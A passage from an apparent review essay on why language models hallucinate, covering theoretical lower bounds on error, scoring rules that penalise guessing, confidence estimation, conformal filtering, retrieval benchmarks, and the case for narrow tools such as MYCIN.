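- **Above the threshold**, the classifier's mistakes are false statements that it accepts. Each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. These statements therefore add at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error.
- **Below the threshold**, the mistakes are true statements that the classifier rejects. Their share of real text is twice their share of the test, because true statements make up only half of the test. The model's total probability below the threshold must match their share of real text to within δ. Valid statements can account for very little of it, since there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the probability goes to false statements.

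A model can avoid errors if the last term, δ, is large enough. If it only ever repeated the 80 birthdays it had learned, it would make no errors. Its δ would be 20%, which would put the guaranteed minimum below zero. But pretraining discourages this. The standard training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to real text, so a model that gave a true statement a probability of zero would have an infinite loss. Less extreme miscalibration also raises the loss. If the accepted statements have too much or too little total probability, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor and rescaling the rest reduces the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the slope of the loss as this factor changes, so training that reaches a minimum brings δ to zero.

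The theorem also covers errors unrelated to rare facts, such as those made by a model that is too simple for its task. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s, predicts each word from only the previous two. It cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". If the only possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind", and the two sentences are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time. A better model eliminates this error, so not every error the theorem covers is permanent.

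Kalai and colleagues also prove a version of this result for questions about patternless facts, where "I don't know" counts as a valid reply. The minimum error rate is again the share of questions that the training text answers exactly once, less some corrections. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. One of the corrections shrinks as the training data grows, from about 12 percentage points with a million examples to about half a point with a billion.

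### Whether declining is a way out

All of this applies to base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training. Kalai and colleagues note that a system could avoid hallucination by answering a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, from a database, using a calculator for arithmetic, and replying "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training moves a model some way in this direction. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, as the theory would predict if post-training trades calibration for fewer errors. Vempala, presenting the work of Kalai and colleagues in a December 2025 talk, said that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucinations, and blamed their persistence partly on tests that reward guessing.

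However, to decline the right questions, a model must distinguish the facts it has learned from plausible falsehoods, which takes memory. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, calculate how much memory is needed. They assume perfect training data and count every statement outside the data as false, so the model only has to recognise the facts in the data and never has to guess whether an unseen statement is true.

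When falsehoods greatly outnumber facts, a model that must accept every fact on the list and may wrongly accept a share ε of the falsehoods needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. That minimum is about 6.6 bits if the model may accept 1% of falsehoods and about 10 bits if it may accept 0.1%. Halving the error rate adds one bit per fact. Even 1% is a lot for birthdays, since the model would accept three or four of the 364 wrong dates for each person. A model with less memory has to accept more falsehoods or reject some facts it was trained on.

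Guo and Li prove that, under the usual logarithmic loss, a model with limited memory does best by giving every fact high confidence and some falsehoods exactly the same confidence, rather than by becoming unsure about everything. A rule such as "answer only if you are at least 90% sure" can't separate those falsehoods from the facts. Guo and Li found this tendency in small models they trained on random strings, and in larger pretrained models they trained further on the ISBNs of real books.

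This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that declining to answer has no downside, but it doesn't set a practical minimum for error. Ten bits per fact is not much for a model with billions of parameters. The argument depends on how little of that capacity goes to rare facts, and Guo and Li suggest that grammar and reasoning take priority in training because they reduce the loss more. Further training on the rare facts would shift more capacity to them. Retrieval would avoid the problem, because the facts would no longer have to fit inside the model.

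### A truth designed to defeat every model

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the broadest claim of inevitability. They treat a language model as a computable function (a procedure that a computer can carry out) that gives one answer to each question. They assume that each question has exactly one correct answer, and they define hallucination as any failure to reproduce the correct answers in full. Their argument needs no assumption about calibration or rare facts.

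The proof is a diagonal argument, a method that Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Xu and colleagues list all the models of a certain kind, including every stage of their training, and all the possible questions. They then construct a "truth" that contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on. With three models and three yes-or-no questions, it might look like this:

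| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | no | **yes** | yes |
| Model C | no | no | **no** |
| Constructed truth | no | no | yes |

Each model is wrong about the answer in bold, and the same construction works for an infinite list. If the correct answer to each question instead differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

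Xu and colleagues prove that for any model there is some possible set of correct answers that it fails to match. The weakness of their argument is that this set depends on the models, and they do not prove that the actual facts of medicine or law form such a set. The theorem also applies to every computable function, including all the ordinary software that banks and hospitals already rely on. It therefore can't show that language models are especially unsuitable for important work, although Xu and colleagues conclude that language models should not make safety-critical decisions without external aids.

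They give some concrete tasks on which models must fail. One is to list every string of a given length made from two characters. There are about 10³⁰ such strings of length 100, too many for any existing model to write out. Another is to decide whether some of the numbers in a set add up to a given total. Most computer scientists believe no fast method exists for this, and if they are right, current models cannot do it for large sets. These limits are real, but they have little to do with invented birthdays or court cases, and a model could also decline such tasks.

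Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also concede that their theorem for individual models does not apply to a model that receives information about the truth from a source other than training examples, such as a database or a search engine. Most commercial assistants can now search the web, so the theorem only partly applies to them.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses a diagonal method to conclude that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". That conclusion does not follow. The method shows that a model will err on infinitely many questions, but as Suzuki argues, these can still be a negligible share of the questions people ask.

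Suzuki's own positive result, that enough good data can make errors rare, has a different weakness, which is that it can require an impractical amount of data. The proof uses a program that memorises every question and answer in its training data and returns a blank for anything else. With enough data, the training set contains almost every question that anyone is likely to ask. But for questions of up to 20 characters in an alphabet of 27 symbols, Suzuki's formula requires more than 10³⁰ training examples, and no method can do much better without assumptions about how language works. Suzuki says the proof was meant to answer the diagonal argument, not to estimate how much data a real model needs.

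### Breadth against validity

Other theorists study whether a model can avoid errors without restricting itself to a small part of what it could say. Kleinberg and Mullainathan, in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), describe this as a game. An adversary chooses a "language", meaning any infinite set of valid strings, from a list of candidates and reveals its strings one by one. The player has to keep producing new strings without ever being told which were wrong, and from some point on all of them must be valid.

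Work from the 1960s showed that the player often can't work out which language the adversary chose. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that the player can still win whenever the candidate languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is good news for language models, since valid output does not require full knowledge of the rules. But the player wins by limiting its output to ever smaller sets of strings.

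Suppose, for example, that the hidden language is either all the positive whole numbers or all of them except one. However many examples the player has seen, any number that has not yet appeared could be the excluded one. A safe strategy is to always name an unseen number larger than the count of examples so far. If the excluded number is 50, the player makes no more errors after 50 examples. But the player can then no longer name any of the smaller unseen numbers, even though at most one of them is invalid.

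Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), proved that the player often cannot achieve both validity and breadth, where breadth means that the strings the player might produce eventually cover the whole language. If the player cannot identify the language from examples, no method in a large class that includes Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can achieve both. Charikar and Pabbaraju independently reached similar negative results in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) then concluded that the conflict is inherent under every formal definition of breadth that researchers had considered by then.

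The conflict is milder if the player does not need to cover everything. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) shows that the player can make only finitely many errors and still produce a positive fraction of the language. Research on how large that fraction can be continued in November 2026 with *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026). *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) instead lets the player keep making errors forever, at a limited rate. A higher permitted rate lets the player handle more collections of languages, but only collections whose languages cannot all be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on benefit.

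These results bear only indirectly on question answering. Someone who asks for a drug's maximum dose needs one correct answer, and it doesn't matter whether the model could produce every other true sentence about the drug. A model could avoid errors entirely by recommending the same three good novels to everyone. But users choose the questions, and a specialist's question may fall in the part of the language that a cautious model avoids. The model must then either decline or risk an error. The theorems are therefore better evidence for a trade-off between errors and coverage than for a minimum error rate.

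### Why expert facts are exposed

Kalai and Vempala's result is the most relevant to experts, because much expert information follows no pattern and is rare in training text. A leading court ruling appears in textbooks, articles and later judgments. But a local court's filing deadline, or the result of a small clinical trial in a rare disease, may appear in only one document, and nobody can work out either from general principles.

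The minimum error rate differs by type of fact. Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of all posts about people's lunches appear exactly once. If so, a calibrated model would invent about half of its statements about lunches. The same model could have a minimum near zero for types of fact that are often repeated in text.

The error rate for a single type of fact can still hide large differences, because it is an average weighted by how often each statement occurs in text. Writers mention famous people's birthdays far more often than other people's, so someone who asks only about obscure people would find a much higher rate than the average. Specialists are in a similar position, because their routine questions are often the ones that the training text covers least.

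More data may not solve this. New documents repeat some old facts, but they also add facts that appear nowhere else. Kalai and Vempala point out that when a collection of data has a few very common items and many rare ones, the share of items that appear exactly once often stays roughly constant as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate documents from training text, so a fact may appear there less often than it did on the web.

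However, some of the best-known expert errors don't fit this explanation. In 2023 a court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting research that cited nonexistent cases. Kalai and Vempala argue that books and articles usually appear in several places, such as catalogues, CVs and other papers' references, so there is no statistical reason for a pretrained model to invent them. The same is probably true of most published court decisions. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause, which is consistent with Guo and Li's argument. A larger model, different training or a database of real references could therefore remove these errors.

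Models also make mistakes with facts they have learned. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, followed by a fact that ruled out one of them. For example, a description might fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi but add that the physicist did not formulate the theory of special relativity. A model may still choose Einstein because training text links him so strongly with relativity. Across 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37% depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Models made many of these errors even though they answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly.

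The same thing happened with everyday decisions. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. On 500 questions like this, Gemini was wrong 3.6% of the time and DeepSeek 36.4%. No theorem about rare facts shows that these errors are unavoidable, and the wide gap between models suggests that developers can remove many of them. A doctor or lawyer who uses a model may be just as exposed to these errors, since an unusual case often differs from a common one in a single detail. But better reasoning won't give a model a filing deadline it never learned, so it has to look the deadline up or decline to answer.

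## The view that models can be made dependable by declining and by consulting sources

A model that never learned a court's filing deadline can still be useful if it declines to answer or looks the deadline up. Some researchers think this is enough to make language models dependable. In their view, a powerful model does not need to have learned every fact, and the theorems about rare facts matter much less once the model no longer has to state those facts from memory. But the model must detect when its answer is likely to be wrong, and it must accurately report what it finds.

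### Why guessing pays

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because tests reward guessing. Most tests, like school exams without negative marking, give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and declining earns none. The model therefore does better by answering whenever *p* is above zero, even when it is guessing a stranger's birthday, where *p* is 1 in 365.

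Developers use test scores to choose between training methods and model versions, so behavior that raises scores tends to end up in the product. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the predecessor of SimpleQA Verified. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. The older model ranks first by accuracy, but for every two extra right answers it gives 49 extra wrong ones, so the newer model scores higher under any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer.

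Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Under its grading instructions, an admission of ignorance could still score lower (3 or 4) than a fair reply with hallucinations in it (5 or 6).

This explanation is plausible, but it understates the laboratories' responsibility. They choose the rewards they use in post-training, and OpenAI was evidently willing to lose two points of accuracy on SimpleQA in exchange for far fewer errors. The tests have also started to change. Artificial Analysis now gives weight to not hallucinating in its main Intelligence Index, so a model that guesses freely scores somewhat lower in a ranking that developers like to quote. However, most of the popular tests in the review still give a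 wrong answer the same score as "I don't know".

### A penalty that matches the stakes

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The tester picks a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with a probability *p* of being right can then expect the following from answering:

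expected score = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

Since 1 − *t* is positive, answering has a positive expected score exactly when *p*, the model's chance of being right, exceeds the threshold *t*.

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
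| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

A model that is 80% sure should answer in the first two cases and decline in the third. (The 2025 paper gives the middle penalty as 2, but its formula yields 3.) The net score in AA-Omniscience corresponds to *t* = 0.5, since it deducts one point for a wrong answer.

Negative marking is an old idea, used in India's engineering entrance exam and once in the American SAT. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) add that the model should be told the penalty before it answers, which they call an "open rubric". They argue that no single penalty suits every use. When they asked three popular assistants what PGGB stands for, each invented an expansion, one of them "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". A made-up expansion is a nuisance, but a made-up capacity limit for a lift could kill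 someone. If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses readily will do best under some penalties and a more cautious one under others. If the question states the penalty, one model can do best under all of them by guessing when it is low, as in a quiz, and declining when it is high, as in a clinic.

Telling a model about the penalty greatly changes its behaviour. In a later run of SimpleQA, reported by Kalai and colleagues in the 2026 paper, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of questions by default and got 16.0% right. When they told it to make its best guess because only right answers earned credit, it declined 1.5% and got 21.8% right. It attempted about 62 more questions in every hundred but got only about six more right. Some of its other answers may have changed too, but by this rough count it would have got about nine in ten of the declined questions wrong. This is some of the best evidence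 for the view, because it means the model could already recognise much of what it did not know.

The results are worse when errors are penalized more heavily. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with several stated penalties. All four declined more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, they all scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. With a penalty of 9, a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure, but a negative score means that more than one in ten of its answers was wrong.

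### Estimating confidence

The threshold rule requires an estimate of *p*, which the model or software around it has to supply. Making this estimate can be easier than answering correctly. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline, while a model that has learned some has to estimate whether it has learned enough to answer.

The simplest method is to ask the model for a probability along with its answer. This works only if the model is well calibrated, and calibration on hard questions has been poor. Kalai and colleagues noted in mid-2025 that most models had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult expert questions. Models have improved since then, but even perfect calibration would not be enough. A model that answers every question wrongly and gives every answer a 0% probability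 is perfectly calibrated but useless. The probabilities also have to differ between right and wrong answers.

Another method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the idea behind it: a model without the necessary knowledge may give incompatible answers to the same question, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. "Semantic entropy" turns the disagreement into a number. Software collects a set of answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

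entropy = −Σ *q* log₂ *q*

where *q* is the share of answers in each group. If nine answers out of ten name Paris and one names Lyon, the entropy is about 0.47 bits. If all ten differ, it is about 3.3 bits. The grouping matters because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different words. The tool then declines when the entropy is above some limit.

Kalai and colleagues tried a simple version in which the model answered each question only twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first one, and otherwise it declined. The table shows the results per 100 SimpleQA questions, without and with the check. The wrong answers are calculated from the published scores by subtracting the score with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer from the accuracy.

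| Model | Right | Wrong | Error rate among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 28% → 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 47% → 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 45% → 37% |

For GPT-5, the check removed 30 wrong answers and seven right ones. That helps anyone who relies on the answers, but the check lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the penalty was stated in the question, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero, where the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining. The gain at zero was only a point or two.

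The table also supports a common objection, that a confident mistake passes any confidence threshold. About a third of the wrong answers from three of the models remained, and about two-thirds of those from Claude Opus 4.5, because the model gave compatible wrong answers both times. Asking ten times instead of twice would catch some of these, but not a misconception that the model has learned.

Users may also dislike a tool that declines so often. With the check, GPT-5 answered only about 56% of questions instead of 93%. SimpleQA is a hard test, and ordinary use would produce fewer refusals, but a developer still has reason to worry that people will switch to a competitor that always answers. Kalai and colleagues mention other alternatives to guessing, such as hedging, leaving out a doubtful detail and asking for clarification. "Sometime in autumn" would have been a true and fairly useful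 answer to the birthday question, although a test that marks every reply as right, wrong or declined has no good way to reward it.

### Signals inside the model

A third way to estimate confidence is to read it from the model's internal activity instead of from what the model writes. For example, Anthropic's researchers found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond to familiar and unfamiliar names. Engineers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, on the internal activity that accompanies answers people have marked right or wrong. A probe takes little compute to run because it needs only one answer. It is reliable only if the new questions resemble those in its training set, and it may learn to detect whether a subject is familiar instead of whether the answer is right.

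An experiment in *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) suggests that slight familiarity with a subject can lead models to guess when they should decline. The experiment put 350 short questions to several models. Some concerned invented artworks and research papers. Others, built from the same templates, concerned real but obscure ones, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models tended to decline the questions about invented items and to guess about the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that invented titles are absent from the training data, while obscure real ones leave just enough of a trace to prompt a guess.

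This is a problem for expert users such as oncologists, who ask about real trials that few people have written about. Models guess on questions like these, so a test of declining that uses invented diseases or fictional court cases will probably make a model look safer than it is. Reasoning helped GPT-5.2, which declined much more often with it than without, especially on obscure items. DeepSeek's models showed the opposite pattern.

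### Conformal methods

None of these scores guarantees an error rate. Conformal methods, a family of statistical techniques, can turn any of them into a rule that does, provided certain assumptions hold. The tool deletes doubtful claims from an answer until the remainder meets a chosen standard. Suppose a hospital wants at least 90% of answers to contain no false claim:

1. Staff collect 99 questions of the kind the tool will face. The model answers them, and software splits each answer into separate claims and gives each claim a confidence score.
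2. Experts mark every claim true or false.
3. For each answer, the software records the highest score that any false claim received, or zero if there were no false claims. Deleting everything at or below that score would leave only true claims.
4. The software sorts the 99 recorded scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as the cut-off.
5. From then on, the tool deletes every claim that scores at or below the cut-off.

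This works because, if a new question comes from the same source as the 99, its highest false score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, ignoring ties. There is a 90% chance that it takes one of the first 90, in which case the cut-off removes every false claim in the answer. In general, with *n* checked questions and a permitted error rate of α, the cut-off is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A lower error rate requires more checking. For a rate of one in a thousand, experts would have to check at least 999 answers, since with fewer the required position is beyond the end of the list.

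The proof makes no assumption about how the language model works, and its guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor. False claims with high confidence scores raise the cut-off, so the tool deletes many true claims along with the false ones.

The guarantee depends on the assumption that new questions come from the same source as the checked ones. A new drug or a revised guideline can break that assumption without any warning to the user. The guarantee also applies only to the average across all questions. If 5% of the hospital's questions concern rare diseases and the tool errs on half of those, it can still meet the 90% standard if it errs on fewer than 8% of the rest. Separate checks for rare diseases would solve this, but they require enough questions on rare diseases and experts to mark the answers.

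### What happens when a model looks something up

Declining leaves the user without an answer, so the other half of the view is that the model should consult sources to find one. To retrieve text from a private collection, software first divides the documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the question the same way and picks the closest passages. To search the web, the model writes a query, and a search engine returns links and short excerpts. The software then opens some of the pages, and the model may search again. In both cases, the software adds the selected text to the prompt, and the model writes an answer, often with citations.

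Each step of retrieval discards material. The automatic judge in HalluHard, for example, uses retrieval to check other models' claims. It searches up to five times for each claim, collects five results each time, opens a few of them and keeps about 1,500 words of the most relevant text. If the decisive sentence is in a footnote that was left out, the model never receives it.

A search may return the wrong document, as with the "MCP" question, or an old version of the right one. The model may also misread what it finds. Vectara's leaderboard measures such misreading in summaries, and *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) extends this to answering questions and turning structured data into prose.

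Models can also cite a real source for a claim it does not support, an error that is harder to notice because checking that the source exists does not reveal it. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model described SimpleQA as covering "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced it. The citation details were correct, but according to the paper, answers to SimpleQA questions must not change over time.

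### Tests with and without search

Search nearly solves the problem of hallucination on short factual questions. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking reached 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA with web search. About 3% of the test's answers are thought to be wrong, so little room for improvement remains. GPT-5 got only 49% in the two-answer experiment, and the description of that experiment doesn't mention a search tool.

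Search also helps with longer answers on well-documented subjects. *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, the companion to OpenAI's chart of errors without browsing, reports rates of 0.6% to 5.7% for five models, including o3 and gpt-5-thinking, on FActScore and two similar tests. Browsing cut o3's rate on the FActScore biographies from 24.2% to no more than 5.7%. It could lower gpt-5-thinking's rate much less, because that model made few errors there even without browsing.

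Google's FACTS tests have four parts: closed-book questions, questions that require search, answers based on a supplied document, and questions about images. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score, averaging 68.8% across the four parts. It scored 69.0% with supplied documents and 46.1% on images, so its closed-book and search scores must average about 80%. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the new model made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the search part and 35% fewer on the closed-book part, so between these two models, looking things up improved more than remembering them. The parts differ in difficulty, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but the 69.0% score shows that having the right document in the prompt did not make the answers reliable.

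HalluHard is closer to professional work. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, medical guidelines and published research, and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. Outside programming, the model under test must cite sources for its factual claims, and the judge samples up to five claims from each reply and looks for the full text of the source. The hallucination rate is the share of claims whose source does not exist or does not support them. For programming it is the share of replies that contain an invented package, import or function. These are the rates, in per cent, for two models from late 2025:

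| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | With search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

The hallucination rates without search are high partly because the models had to cite sources from memory. A true claim with a bad citation counts as a hallucination here, so a rate of 84% does not mean that 84% of the claims were false. Search halved Claude's average rate, but Claude did slightly worse with it on programming, and GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse with it on law.

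On the research questions, Fan and colleagues also counted how often the citation itself was wrong. Search cut that rate from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Subtracting these figures from the overall rates gives the approximate share of claims that cited a real source which did not support them. With search, that share fell from about 45% to 23% for Claude. GPT-5.2-thinking invented far fewer papers with search but misreported real ones almost as often, in about 46% of claims compared with 47% without it.

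One likely reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, so they may have cited papers after seeing only an excerpt or an abstract. A better PDF reader could remove many of these errors, which makes them a less permanent problem than errors about facts that appear nowhere online. Fan and colleagues also found that Claude cited encyclopedic pages much more often, while GPT more often cited research papers. Claude's lower rate may therefore partly reflect citing sources that are easier to report correctly, and a specialist might prefer the papers.

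The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, while the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. That check covered only ten replies with about 120 claims. This is enough to trust a fall from 60% to 30%, but not a difference of two percentage points between models.

Long conversations create a further problem because a model can treat its own earlier mistakes as sources. Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply reappeared later in the conversation. In the subjects that required citations, error rates generally rose from one turn to the next. Starting a new conversation for a new question is an easy precaution.

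A model that can search still needs to be able to decline. If it finds nothing useful about a local court's filing deadline, it must choose between guessing and saying "I don't know", and a test that scores only accuracy still rewards guessing. Search can make the choice harder, since a page about a neighbouring court's deadline gives the model something plausible to cite. The threshold for answering must reflect how well the page supports the answer, as well as how sure the model is.

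## The view that high-stakes work needs limited but dependable tools

Even a model that searches well and often declines will sometimes give a neighbouring court's deadline as the right one, and nobody knows beforehand which question will bring out the mistake. Some people conclude that where mistakes are very costly, a tool that does less but behaves predictably is the better choice. The argument has four steps:

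1. In some settings, a wrong answer costs far more than no answer.
2. The errors of a general-purpose model are hard to predict and hard to spot.
3. People can test a narrower tool across the whole range of questions it accepts, so they know how often and where it fails.
4. In those settings, people should therefore prefer the narrower tool, even though it answers fewer questions.

Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025) reach much the same conclusion in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, a paper on how companies use AI. They start from an old idea in social science that no theory can be general, accurate and simple at once. In their view, specialised systems are better suited to high-stakes work within one field, while general-purpose models can handle broad, low-stakes tasks.

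Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, makes a related claim about agents, models that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at the ICML machine-learning conference in Seoul, he said that for now agents can have "only two out of these three properties": being general-purpose, being automated and doing high-stakes work. A bank's payment software is automated and does high-stakes work, but engineers built it for one purpose. A general-purpose model can sort holiday photos unsupervised because little depends on the result. A doctor can use a general-purpose model for treatment decisions by checking everything it writes, but then the work is no longer automated.

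Only the payment software is a limited tool, and Narayanan is more hopeful about other kinds. In the transcript on his newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, he expects agents that collaborate with people to be much more successful for now than agents that work alone. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) also object to autonomy more than to generality. They argue that the risk to people rises as people hand over more control, and that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. So someone can accept the first two premises and still reject the conclusion, as long as a person stays in charge and catches the model's errors.

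When a reader complained that the talk barely explained what "high-stakes" and "automated" mean, Narayanan replied on AI as Normal Technology that his view was "ultimately an empirical claim". A year after first posting it, he had still not seen a convincing example of an agent in use with all three properties. The reader had a point, because loose definitions make it easy to dismiss a counterexample as not quite automated or not quite high-stakes. Narayanan thinks that much more reliable models, or insurance for the damage agents do, could make the claim obsolete.

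### Costly errors and unpredictable ones

A wrong answer about a drug dose can do more harm than no answer. The harm from mistakes may also explain where agents already work well. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says that tools that research a question and write a report have been more useful than agents that shop online. A bad report wastes some reading time, which is less harmful than losing money on a bad purchase.

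Most of the evidence that general-purpose models are unpredictable comes from tests of agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates reliability from capability and divides it into four parts: whether a system behaves the same way each time, copes with small changes in conditions, and can recognise when it is likely to fail, and how bad its failures are. In his keynote, Narayanan explained the first part using an agent with 70% accuracy. The agent might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, so a company could use it for just those tasks. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing on any task, which he called "pretty useless" for deployment. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these two cases.

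Narayanan's team then tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. This is good evidence that capability can improve without a matching improvement in reliability. It is weaker evidence about closed-book questions, where some models already decline to answer many of the questions they would get wrong.

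### Four kinds of limited tool

Whether people can test a narrower tool across its whole range depends on its design, and "limited" covers several designs that have little in common.

| Kind of tool | What it guarantees | What it leaves open | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database, or a system that returns only existing passages | The returned text is in the collection, word for word | Whether the text is true, current and relevant | It returns a rule that the court has since replaced |
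| Rule-based system | The same inputs give the same output, and an expert can trace the rules behind it | Whether the rules are right and complete | It gives no warning because no rule covers the case |
| Proof checker | Every step of an accepted proof follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement means what people intended | It accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement |
| Language model for one field | Nothing about any single answer | Everything that a general-purpose model leaves open | It states a plausible falsehood about its own field |

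A system that can only quote its sources cannot misreport what they say, although the sources may be wrong. Misreporting real papers remained a common error on HalluHard, even when models could search. The system may quote an irrelevant passage, but the reader can see that it is irrelevant.

Structured databases can also combine facts. Hawkins, Zaroukian and Raglin, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, give the example of a military unit that must reach a target by a certain time. Software with a formal model of vehicles, fuel, distance and terrain can work out whether the unit will arrive in time, and its answer is certain as long as the data are right. But such a model takes a lot of work to build and is hard to adapt when the relationships between things change, not just the data.

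A drug-interaction checker is a familiar rule-based system. It compares each pair of drugs on a patient's list with a table of known interactions. A patient on ten drugs has 45 pairs, and the software checks all of them, whereas a tired person might skip one. If no warning appears, the combination may be safe, or a new drug may be missing from the table. A good checker flags drugs that are missing. Rules can also be wrong. Hawkins and colleagues point out that if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, it follows that penguins can fly. The reasoning is valid, but the first rule is false, and software that applies it will make the same mistake every time.

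Language models built for a single field belong in a different category from limited but dependable tools, because narrowing the subject doesn't change how the model produces a statement. Hasan and colleagues describe BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters that Bloomberg trained mainly on financial text. It did better than GPT-3 on financial tasks and worse outside finance, but GPT-4, a larger general-purpose model, later beat it on specialised financial tasks. Users can also type anything into a single-field model, so nobody can test it on every possible input. Such a model may still make fewer errors than a general-purpose one, but its design doesn't guarantee this, and finding out requires testing the two against each other.

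### MYCIN

MYCIN is a useful test of the argument because it was a narrow tool that performed well but never entered clinical use. Researchers at Stanford began developing it in 1972 to advise doctors on antibiotics for blood infections, and later extended it to meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord.

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted of about 600 rules. A typical one, from a simplified later version of the program, applies if the sample came from blood, the organism is rod-shaped and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), and the patient has serious burns. It then counts as weak evidence, with a weight of 0.4, that the organism is *Pseudomonas*. Weights run from −1 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. When two rules support the same conclusion with weights *x* and *y*, the combined weight is

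*x* + *y* − *xy*

so weights of 0.8 and 0.5 combine to give 0.9.

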